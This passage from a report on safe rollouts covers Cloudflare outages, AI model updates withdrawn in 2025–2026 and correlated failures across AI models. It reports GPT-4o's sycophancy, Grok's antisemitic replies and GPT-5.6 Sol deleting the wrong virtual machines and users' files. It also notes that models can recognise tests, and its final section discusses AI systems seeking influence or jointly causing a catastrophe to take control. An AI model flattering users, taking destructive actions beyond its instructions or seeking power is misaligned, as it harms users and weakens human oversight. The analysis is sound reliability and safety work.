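Many customers could restore their own prefixes from the dashboard, but the hosting company Laravel (2026) found this option locked and was affected for about three and a quarter hours. About 300 prefixes had also lost their settings, and engineers finished restoring them at 23:03 UTC, just over five hours after the outage began. (Tuber and Trumic give the duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline shows 5 hours and 7 minutes.) Cloudflare was still building a rollback system for this kind of data.

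Cloudflare then planned a circuit breaker, which would halt changes that happen too fast or affect too many customers. A limit of 50 withdrawals, for example, would have stopped the task in less than three minutes. This is the same kind of safeguard as the trading limits that Knight Capital lacked.

*Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the engineers were trying to make a dangerous manual job safer when they ran into an unknown bug in the automation. *Cloudflare outage on June 21, 2022* (Strickx and Hartman, 2022) describes a similar case, in which a project to make Cloudflare's busiest locations more resilient caused an outage in 19 data centers. These cases are a good reason to stage repairs as carefully as any other change, but not to avoid them, since staff deleting prefixes by hand could also have made a serious mistake.

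### Outages since the repairs

No known outage since spring 2026 has tested the repairs with a fault like those of 2025. Combs (2026) reported in *Widespread outage hits X, Reddit, Teams, Cloudflare and other services* that X, Reddit and Microsoft Teams were among the services with problems on June 22, 2026. According to Pulsetic's *Cloudflare Status · History · Incident #4838* (2026), Cloudflare was investigating a cut fiber-optic cable in eastern North America, and its engineers relieved most of the congestion within about three hours by rerouting traffic. If a cut cable caused the outage, it didn't test the repairs, because staged configuration can't prevent that kind of fault.

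Smaller incidents are common. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* (2026) counts between 78 and 95 incidents in each full month from April to September 2026, with no clear trend. These counts are a poor measure of how well the repairs worked, because they include delayed e-mails and brief problems in single cities, and the history has no figures from before April for comparison.

The absence of another worldwide outage is encouraging but weak evidence that the repairs work. If such outages happened at random once every two years on average, the chance of seeing none in seven months would be about 75% even without repairs. The number of bad changes that Snapstone has stopped would be much more informative, but Cloudflare's account of the completed project does not include it.

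On November 26, 2026, Cloudflare's control plane, which includes the dashboard and the APIs that customers' programs use to change settings, had a partial outage. *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (outages.live, 2026) reports that stored pages and security features at the edge of the network were unaffected. Because this data plane kept working, visitors could still reach customers' websites.

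## AI model updates withdrawn after release, 2025–2026

A bad update to an AI model may cause no errors. The model still answers every request promptly, but its answers are flattering, careless or offensive, which ordinary health gates don't measure. Between April 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each had to reverse or patch changes of this kind, often after users complained. By contrast, when Cloudflare's servers began returning errors in December 2025, its alarms went off three minutes later.

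### Four ways to change every copy

A hosted AI model runs on its company's servers, where many identical copies share the work. The company can change the behavior of all the copies through four channels.

A company can release new weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to some customers or products before others. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra first to a limited group of organizations and promised it to paying subscribers and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A month earlier, it had put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT while its coding tool, Codex, kept the July version under the same name (OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026)). Restoring old weights is fairly slow, taking about a day in the one case with a published time.

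A *system prompt* is the written instructions that a company places before every conversation with its model. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that changing it can alter a model's behavior quickly without a full update. Companies can roll out a prompt change in stages, as with any other configuration, and reverse it by restoring the old text. In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found a new line in its published prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's chief engineer told users that the company had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

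The *serving software* runs the model and turns its calculations into text. Companies keep changing it to save money. Operators can release each change to some servers or one type of chip first, and roll it back like other code.

The product surrounding a model determines how long it reasons, which tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it receives. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, with no change to the model itself, improved at a set of puzzles when the software kept its earlier reasoning and shortened long histories. Companies can release product changes in stages, as they do with other software, but if part of the product runs on customers' computers, those customers may not get a repair until they update.

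### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, before it prepared another in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how such updates work. The model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data.

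Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

Before release, the update generally did well on offline tests, which use prepared questions. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, a kind of canary in which a small number of users got the new version and their reactions were compared with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy.

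OpenAI chose to rely on the measurements. It began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous weights on Monday, April 28. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

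About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI monitored the update for two days after the full release. Limiting the update to 5% of users for those two days would have exposed perhaps 25 million people. But this would have helped only if someone had read what those users wrote, since the A/B test results were good.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the A/B test over its testers. This is persuasive in hindsight, though a vague feeling is a weak reason to cancel an update that users prefer. A less drastic response would have been to delay the release for a few days and write a test for what the testers had sensed. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and promised to block releases over concerns about behavior, even when A/B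 tests look good.

### Why approval ratings can't reveal flattery

Azure Front Door's health gate failed because servers reported success too early. OpenAI's A/B test had a different problem. People tend to like being flattered, so running the test longer might not have helped.

Suppose the average rating of an answer is

*R* = *U* + *cF*,

where *U* is how useful the answer is, *F* is how flattering it is, and *c* is how strongly users reward flattery. If an update lowers *U* by 2 points and raises *F* by 10, and *c* is 0.5, the rating rises by 3. The gate passes an update that made the answers worse.

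A larger canary doesn't help. Suppose 80% of ratings are positive for the old version and 82% for the new one. With 1,000 ratings per version, the difference could easily be chance. With 100,000 per version, it is about 11 times the standard error, so the gate would almost certainly pass the update.

OpenAI used thumbs-up data both to train the update and to judge it, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would also do well on the test. This resembles a common-mode failure, in which identical backup computers fail together because they share the same flaw.

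A useful gate needs a measure that flattery can't improve. For example, testers could show the model a poor business plan, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare its verdicts. A large gap would reveal flattery, even if users liked the answers. But somebody has to think of testing for flattery first, whereas a crash detector works for almost any fault that causes a crash.

### Grok, July 2025

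At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI changed code that supplied instructions to Grok's account on X. Within a day, Grok was praising Hitler and posting antisemitic replies, sometimes unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the change had restored old instructions the company no longer meant to use. Knight Capital's new flag reactivated Power Peg in much the same way.

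xAI's engineers removed instructions in a series of experiments to find the ones responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are "politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and keep the reply engaging. Grok therefore tended to repeat and reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. The experiments are good evidence that these lines caused the behavior, although xAI's is the only detailed account of them. Grok's published system prompt had also changed around that time, and Hansen linked the rightward shift in its answers to the new wording.

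xAI noticed the replies the next morning and disabled the account after the change had been live for 16 hours. A rule like Amazon's against starting releases at night might have saved several hours here. Pausing the account was a crude but effective kill switch. xAI then deleted the old code and began publishing the new system prompt on GitHub, where outsiders can check it.

The company also worked to remove the posts, and credited X's millions of users with helping it find problems quickly (CBS News). Users could help only because Grok's replies were public. PolitiFact counts this as Grok's third such incident in about five months, after the February prompt change and a period in May when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted.

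### Claude, August–September 2025

The next incidents left the weights unchanged. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and three faults in its serving systems overlapped in late summer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them:

- A routing fault sent some requests to the wrong kind of server. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.
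- A bad configuration on servers with Google's chips corrupted some of the text that several models produced.
- A latent fault in Google's compiler, which translates programs for those chips, disrupted the step that picks out the most likely next words. It affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

The routing fault affected a small percentage of requests from August 5, grew much worse from August 29, and lasted until September 4, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic said detailed user reports helped it find and isolate the faults.

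Exposure looks larger when counted in users rather than requests. If 1% of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 50 requests has about a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer. Anthropic reported in its postmortem that about 30% of people using Claude Code, its coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

Using several kinds of chip gave Anthropic some protection, because two of the three faults affected only Google's chips. But it also made the faults harder to diagnose, because users reported different symptoms at different rates, which didn't point to any single cause. Alternating good and bad files confused Cloudflare's engineers in a similar way that November.

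Faults in serving software should be easier to catch than flattery because the same weights and request should give nearly the same probabilities on any chip. A test can compare those probabilities with a trusted copy's. The programmer Mike Hearn criticized the apparent lack of such automatic tests, noting that Anthropic's example for the compiler fault printed its output without checking it. Anthropic promised more sensitive quality tests, in more places, and better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy.

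### Claude Code, March–April 2026

Six months later, three changes to the product around Claude led to another confusing mix of complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes each change in unusual detail.

On March 4, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium because long waits sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, the medium setting had given only slightly worse results with much shorter delays. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the medium default, and the company restored the high default on April 7.

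On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug.

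An hour of idleness triggered this latent fault, a condition that a short automated test would rarely include. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10. Engineers later asked Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7 to review the faulty code, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

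On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited most final responses to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests while removing prompt lines one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. They removed the instruction on April 20.

A drop that small is hard to detect. If an update lowered a model's pass rate on a test from 70% to 67%, engineers would need about 3,700 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Running the same tasks on both versions can reduce that number.

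Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will also gradually roll out changes that might make Claude less capable, with "soak periods" (its term for bake time). More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, which fixes a basic weakness in the old arrangement, where staff served as the canary but ran different software from the public.

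### GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026

In 2026 models were also carrying out tasks on people's computers, where a failure could do more harm than a bad answer. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9. Two days later, 金融界's *GPT-5.6 Sol上线2天曝删文件bug，前HyperWrite CEO中招，文件恢复概率极低* (2026), a Chinese news brief, reported that the model had deleted users' files. Matt Shumer, who founded the AI company OthersideAI, lost almost everything on his Mac. 鹭羽's *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (2026) reports that the developer Bruno Lemos lost a live database after asking for some test data, but had made a backup an hour earlier.

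*大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026) states that OpenAI warned in its safety report, two weeks before release, that Sol tended to treat any action as allowed unless someone had clearly forbidden it. In one internal case, a user asked Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. It couldn't find them, so it deleted 5, 6 and 7 instead. OpenAI expected destructive actions to be rare, but nobody has published a rate.

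OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files and called the deletions honest mistakes (Jucan, 2026, *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*). The explanation comes from an AI-written DoNews brief, *OpenAI回应GPT-5.6 Sol误删用户文件事件*, so its details are less certain. Users had given Sol full access to their computers, without an isolated workspace or automatic review. Sol then wrongly changed the setting for the location of a user's personal folder and deleted the whole folder. As of July 16, OpenAI was updating its developer prompt and adding safeguards.

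The company did not withdraw the model. Codex was still using the July version on August 6, so the company had to make its quick repairs in the prompt and the product.

Pre-release testing can easily miss rare faults. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI simulated its behavior on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If a model deleted the wrong files once in 100,000 tasks, a simulation of that size would have only about a 42% chance of including at least one case. At a million tasks a day, about ten users would lose files daily.

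### Time to detection and reversal

| Change | Exposure | Who noticed, and when | Time until reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o weights | ChatGPT, with 500 million weekly users | OpenAI, partly from user feedback, after about 3 days | About 5 days |
| Grok instructions | Public replies on X | xAI, the next morning | 16 hours until xAI disabled the account |
| Claude routing | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in an hour | Users' reports helped Anthropic find it after several weeks | 30 days |
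| Claude Code default | Users who kept the default | Users, soon after release | 34 days |
| Claude Code reasoning bug | Sessions idle for over an hour | Users; finding the cause took over a week | 15 days |
| Claude Code length limits | Claude Code users | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 4 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol deletions | Users who gave it full access | Users, within 2 days | Not withdrawn; repairs under way after 7 days |

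Anthropic's ordinary outages were much shorter than the routing fault that degraded Sonnet 4 for a month. On September 4, 2025, Opus 4.1 began returning errors at 14:30 UTC. Anthropic posted a notice 21 minutes later, and errors were back to normal after 45 minutes (Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude 4.1 Opus* (2025)). Anthropic ended the routing fault the same day, but it had lasted almost a thousand times as long as the outage. Another outage, on September 15, took 12 minutes to announce and an hour to end (Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.1* (2025)).

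Software can count errors, but someone has to judge whether an answer is bad. Users complain about bad answers, though Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, observes that reports of declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic confirmed the decline in these two models. A new version of its serving software had caused it, and Anthropic rolled the software back after 56.5 hours.

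Rolling back a model also repairs less than restoring a web service. When a web service recovers, visitors can usually load the page they wanted. Restoring GPT-4o's old weights on Tuesday did not help someone who had acted on bad advice on Saturday. If the update led one in a million of its 500 million weekly users to make a serious mistake, that would be 500 people, too few and too scattered to show up in any average rating. If a model deletes files, users can recover them only from a backup they had already made.

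### Blocking a release and keeping the old version

Because withdrawing a model repairs so little, stopping a bad one before release matters more than it does for most software. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*), though it had planned to launch the model in October (The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It is encouraging that safety concerns can now stop a major release, since testers' doubts could not stop an update in April 2025.

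OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, partly because models can sometimes recognize a test.

Companies also need a good version to return to. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI has set a date for retiring GPT-5.6 while it introduces GPT-6.2, over the objections of users who consider the replacement worse. If GPT-6.2 develops a problem after that date, those users would depend on OpenAI to restore an older model. An older model may also have worse faults. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, so going back to Sol to escape a new fault could roughly double the rate of that behavior.

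## How far AI models fail together

When one AI model misbehaves, its users could switch to a different model or have a second one check its work. Both measures work only if the second model does not fail in the same way. Theorists had already studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes.

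### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates, taking turns in random order. Each firm can use its own method or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The paper shows that both firms can have good reason to choose the shared algorithm, yet hire worse people on average than if both had kept their own methods.

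Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two unsuitable. Each firm's own method ranks the excellent candidate first 80% of the time and last otherwise, and the two methods err independently. The shared algorithm ranks that candidate first 90% of the time and last otherwise. A firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate is then:

| | The other firm uses its own method | The other firm uses the shared algorithm |
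|---|---|---|
| Uses its own method | 48% | 44% |
| Uses the shared algorithm | 54% | 45% |

The shared algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Both firms then miss the excellent candidate 10% of the time, compared with 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if they had kept their own methods. The shared algorithm is more accurate, but the second firm can no longer correct the first firm's mistakes.

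This loss can occur without a shock or unusual input. But it disappears if the shared algorithm is accurate enough (above 96% in this example), and it depends on the firms' own methods failing independently. Would two different AI models also fail independently if the firms used those instead?

### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public collections. Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same answer when both were wrong.

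When both models in a pair answered a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have more choices, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms all used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. If the firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get none. When each firm picked a model at random from the 20 available, about 20% got none, because different models often rejected the same people. Some of that agreement is desirable, since a few applicants may be unsuitable for the job.

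Shared mistakes also make models less reliable at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning about hard inputs to such pairs. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that one model makes a mistake on task *x*, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the checker misses it. The share of tasks that end with an undetected mistake is

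E[*b*] E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The covariance is positive if the tasks that are hard for one model also tend to be hard for the other. Suppose the first model makes mistakes on 10% of tasks and the checker has a 20% chance of missing a mistake, averaged over all tasks. If difficulty affected neither rate, 2% of tasks would end with an undetected mistake. Suppose instead that a tenth of the tasks are hard. The first model makes mistakes on 55% of these and the checker misses 65% of the mistakes, compared with 5% and 15% on the rest. The averages are the same, but 4.25% of tasks end with an undetected mistake, more than twice as many.

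### Many versions of a program, written by AI

Two groups tested whether AI-written programs fail more independently than the human-written ones that Knight and Leveson studied in 1986.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems from programming contests. The models wrote solutions in five languages, in response to three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, then combined the rest into groups that decided by majority vote.

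A single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time. Voting among three programs raised this to 90%, and among five to 91%. If the five had failed independently, voting would have raised it to roughly 95%. The actual gain from five programs was only 44% of what independence would have allowed, and just 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt style made little difference.

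The failures overlapped even more on the unusual inputs that often trigger latent faults, such as the largest permitted input. Programs that fail on different tests can also share a fault. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most reflected the same misconception. They used totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how its values were arranged.

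In June 2026, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus) repeated the 1986 experiment more directly, using its original specification for a missile-launch program. The researchers used five coding agents, tools that let a model write and test programs, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran each program on a million random inputs.

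On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, but a much smaller circle can contain the points when they form a long, flat triangle.

Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average. A group of three failed on 131 on average, and no group failed on more than 419. Much of the benefit comes from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173.

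This protection is useful because an operator rarely knows in advance which version is bad. But it costs more than using the best version and may be no more accurate. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, the most reliable pair of models reached 97%, while the better model in that pair reached 98% by itself.

### Forecasts and trades

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models work almost like a single source.

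The figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and both models' errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently pick numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If half the answers are "yes", the outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.0225. The correlation between their errors is then

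0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0225) ≈ 0.92,

even though the forecasts have nothing to do with each other. A better test would compare the models with people of similar accuracy on the same questions. Spiro also looked for signs that AI forecasts had influenced people on the forecasting site Metaculus, and found none, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

In September 2026 Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. For each model, they removed the part of its trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left. If these leftovers have variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between models, the variance of their average over *N* models is

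(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks only the first term. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. With these values, using ten models instead of one would reduce the variance by about 47%, and no number of models could reduce it by more than about 52%.

They then simulated a market of AI models and participants who traded at random. With accurate information, the models moved prices closer to the true value. In another condition, every model received commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower one. When all the traders were AI models, the price was then five to seven times as far from the true value as with random trading alone.

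Each simulation used copies of a single model, so none directly tested whether a mixture of models would do better. But the false commentary misled all three models tested, including models from Anthropic and Google, so a mixture of them would probably have done badly too. Like the policy that crashed Google Cloud in every region in June 2025, the commentary reached every copy at once.

### Does it matter who made the model?

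Ross and colleagues found that more capable models traded more alike, but that sharing a provider made no significant difference. They conclude that using models from more providers does not address the main cause of shared failures. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that models from the same company shared more mistakes, even after allowing for accuracy.

| Study | What was compared | Effect of a common source |
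|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 349 models | Agreement on wrong answers 6.6 points higher for the same company, and 7.6 points for the same basic design |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | 71 models | 2.2 points higher for the same company |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Groups of five programs | 24% of the possible gain with one model, 44% with several |
| Ron and colleagues | Pairs of faulty programs | Failed on identical inputs in 65% of pairs from the same coding agent, and 55% from different ones |
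| Ross and colleagues | 21 pairs of models | No significant effect of the provider |

The conflict is smaller than it looks. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The Hugging Face collection has more than 60,000 pairs, enough to detect much smaller differences.

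Both groups are right that choosing models from different companies does little to guarantee that they fail independently. On Helm, raising both models' accuracy from average to one standard deviation above average adds about 13.5 points to their agreement on wrong answers, while coming from the same company adds 2.2 points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds about 5 points, less than coming from the same company does. Whether accuracy or a shared company matters more depends on the models and questions that researchers choose.

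In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, however, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Weaker models often made the same simple mistakes, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, which the strongest models avoided. Kim and colleagues used a different measure. They looked only at questions that both models got wrong and checked whether the models chose the same wrong answer. As models improve, the questions they still miss may be the ones with a particularly tempting wrong answer. If the answer key were wrong, two models that both answered correctly would also appear to share an error.

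Models from different companies can also have a common origin. Developers often use distillation, in which they train one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (October 2026), Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues measured how many different attacks it took to break a given share of a group of models. After they trained the models on the same teacher's outputs, fewer attacks were enough. The number fell before the individual models became noticeably easier to break, so testing each one separately would have missed the early change.

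Ghanem points out that models from different vendors usually learn from much of the same public text and code, and treats independence as a property of a pair of models. A company choosing a second model should therefore test whether it fails on the same tasks as the first. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, the pair that overlapped least, one model from OpenAI and one from Google, achieved 69% of the possible gain when voting in groups of five, compared with 44% overall.

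### How much agreement would independence produce?

All these comparisons need an estimate of how often independent models would agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of estimate can remove most of the apparent excess agreement.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. A simple baseline multiplies their accuracies and their error rates, so they should both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions, including 4% where both are wrong. If they instead match on 76% and are both wrong on 8%, this looks like evidence that they share flaws.

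But suppose half the questions are easy, and both models always get them right. On the other half, each model is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. They match on all the easy questions and on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the hard ones, so they match on 76% overall. In this example, allowing for difficulty removes the entire excess.

Jo and colleagues made this kind of adjustment to the data Kim and colleagues used. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, a clear pattern remained and seemed to follow who had built the models, which supports the view that a common source matters.

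Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide a real monoculture. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the shared errors seemed to vanish, because any question that all of the models missed counted as hard. The shared errors reappeared as they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

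The cause of the overlap often doesn't matter to someone who wants a backup. In the example above, the first model fails on 20% of questions and the second also fails on 40% of those, so the user gets no correct answer on 8% of questions, whether or not the two models count as statistically independent. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. If the models share a flaw, a model from a different source might help, but if the questions are hard, the user may need a person or a different kind of tool.

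### The case for a shared algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. Raghavan is also one of the two researchers behind the 2021 result.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that firms sharing a hiring algorithm need not leave more people without a job, because that number depends on how many jobs there are. They are responding to the common objection that an applicant rejected by one firm would then be rejected by all of them. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one person is left out whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being that person either way. A shared algorithm may change who is left out, but it need not be harder on any particular group.

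They also find that arguments about applicants' control over their own prospects can support either a single algorithm or separate ones. A single algorithm gives people one target to manipulate, but separate algorithms tend to favor those who can afford to send more applications.

The loss in the 2021 model is also limited. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that firms free to choose their own methods achieve at least half of the best possible total value, and usually much more. In the example with the excellent candidate, monoculture only reduced the chance of hiring that person from 96% to 90%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

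Monoculture can also benefit from diversity if the shared algorithm is an ensemble, which combines the judgments of several algorithms. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan found that a shared ensemble chose the best people, firms using separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. They acknowledge that such an ensemble may be too expensive to build.

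The objection they take most seriously is that a monoculture explores too little. If a shared algorithm underrates a good option early on, everyone may stop trying it and never discover the mistake. In their simulations of repeated choices between two options, society identified the better one more often when separate groups learned from their own experience.

These are good replies about hiring, but they offer less reassurance about outages. Jobs are limited, so rejecting one applicant leaves an opening for another. When a model fails at every hospital that uses it, no other hospital benefits, and the number of failures is not fixed in advance. An ensemble may make better decisions, but if every firm runs the same one, a crash in the software that combines the judgments would stop them all.

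### Shared triggers that tests rarely contain

Most of these studies measured mistakes on sampled tasks. Even a sample of a million inputs, like a small canary deployment, will probably miss a trigger that occurs once in ten million requests, so two models could share the fault and still pass every test.

How often two models make the same everyday mistakes is a poor guide to whether they share such a fault. Many of the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 came from one company's prompts, training or software, so another company's model would probably have kept working, even if the two models usually gave the same wrong answers. Two models that seldom make the same mistakes could still both have learned a harmful response to one rare phrase in public text.

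A gap in shared training data can also make models fail together. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) consider a small group of qualified people who are missing from the data that several firms use. Every firm's model may then reject them, even if it is accurate for everyone else. If the group makes up one person in 10,000 and the data cover 10,000 people chosen at random, there is a 37% chance that the data include nobody from the group. Training more models on the same data doesn't fill the gap. Reducing the chance to 1% would take data on about 46,000 people.

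Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' work on distillation comes closest to measuring shared triggers, because they searched for inputs that would break several models instead of relying on ordinary tasks to expose them. But they searched for deliberate attacks, and accidental triggers may be quite different. A more direct experiment would plant a harmless trigger in a small part of the training data, train several different models on that data, and count how many respond to the trigger.

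## Containing misbehavior shared by every copy of an AI model

All copies of an AI model run on the same weights, so they share any hidden fault, while different models may not. In the incidents of 2025 and 2026, a company could repair or withdraw its model with little disruption elsewhere. Avoiding that disruption becomes harder as more essential work depends on the model's copies.

### A failure too large to recover from

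In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that society could eventually become unable to recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack might push a few AI systems into conditions unlike those in their training. Their failures would worsen the disturbance and push more systems into unfamiliar conditions. By then people might depend on these systems too heavily to manage without them, and reducing that dependence in advance could be very expensive.

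Christiano also feared that training would produce some systems that tend to increase their own influence. As long as people could correct or replace such systems, good behavior would be their best way to gain influence. That incentive would disappear once people could no longer recover from a large failure.

One commenter objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other. Society might not recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but this is unlikely because the leaders would have to coordinate. Another commenter replied that causing a catastrophe might be a faster or surer way to gain influence, especially if the systems expected people to take back control. Close coordination might not be necessary either, since many military commanders seized power without it in China's warlord era. The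 first commenter still thought a joint catastrophe would be difficult for systems about as powerful as companies, but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

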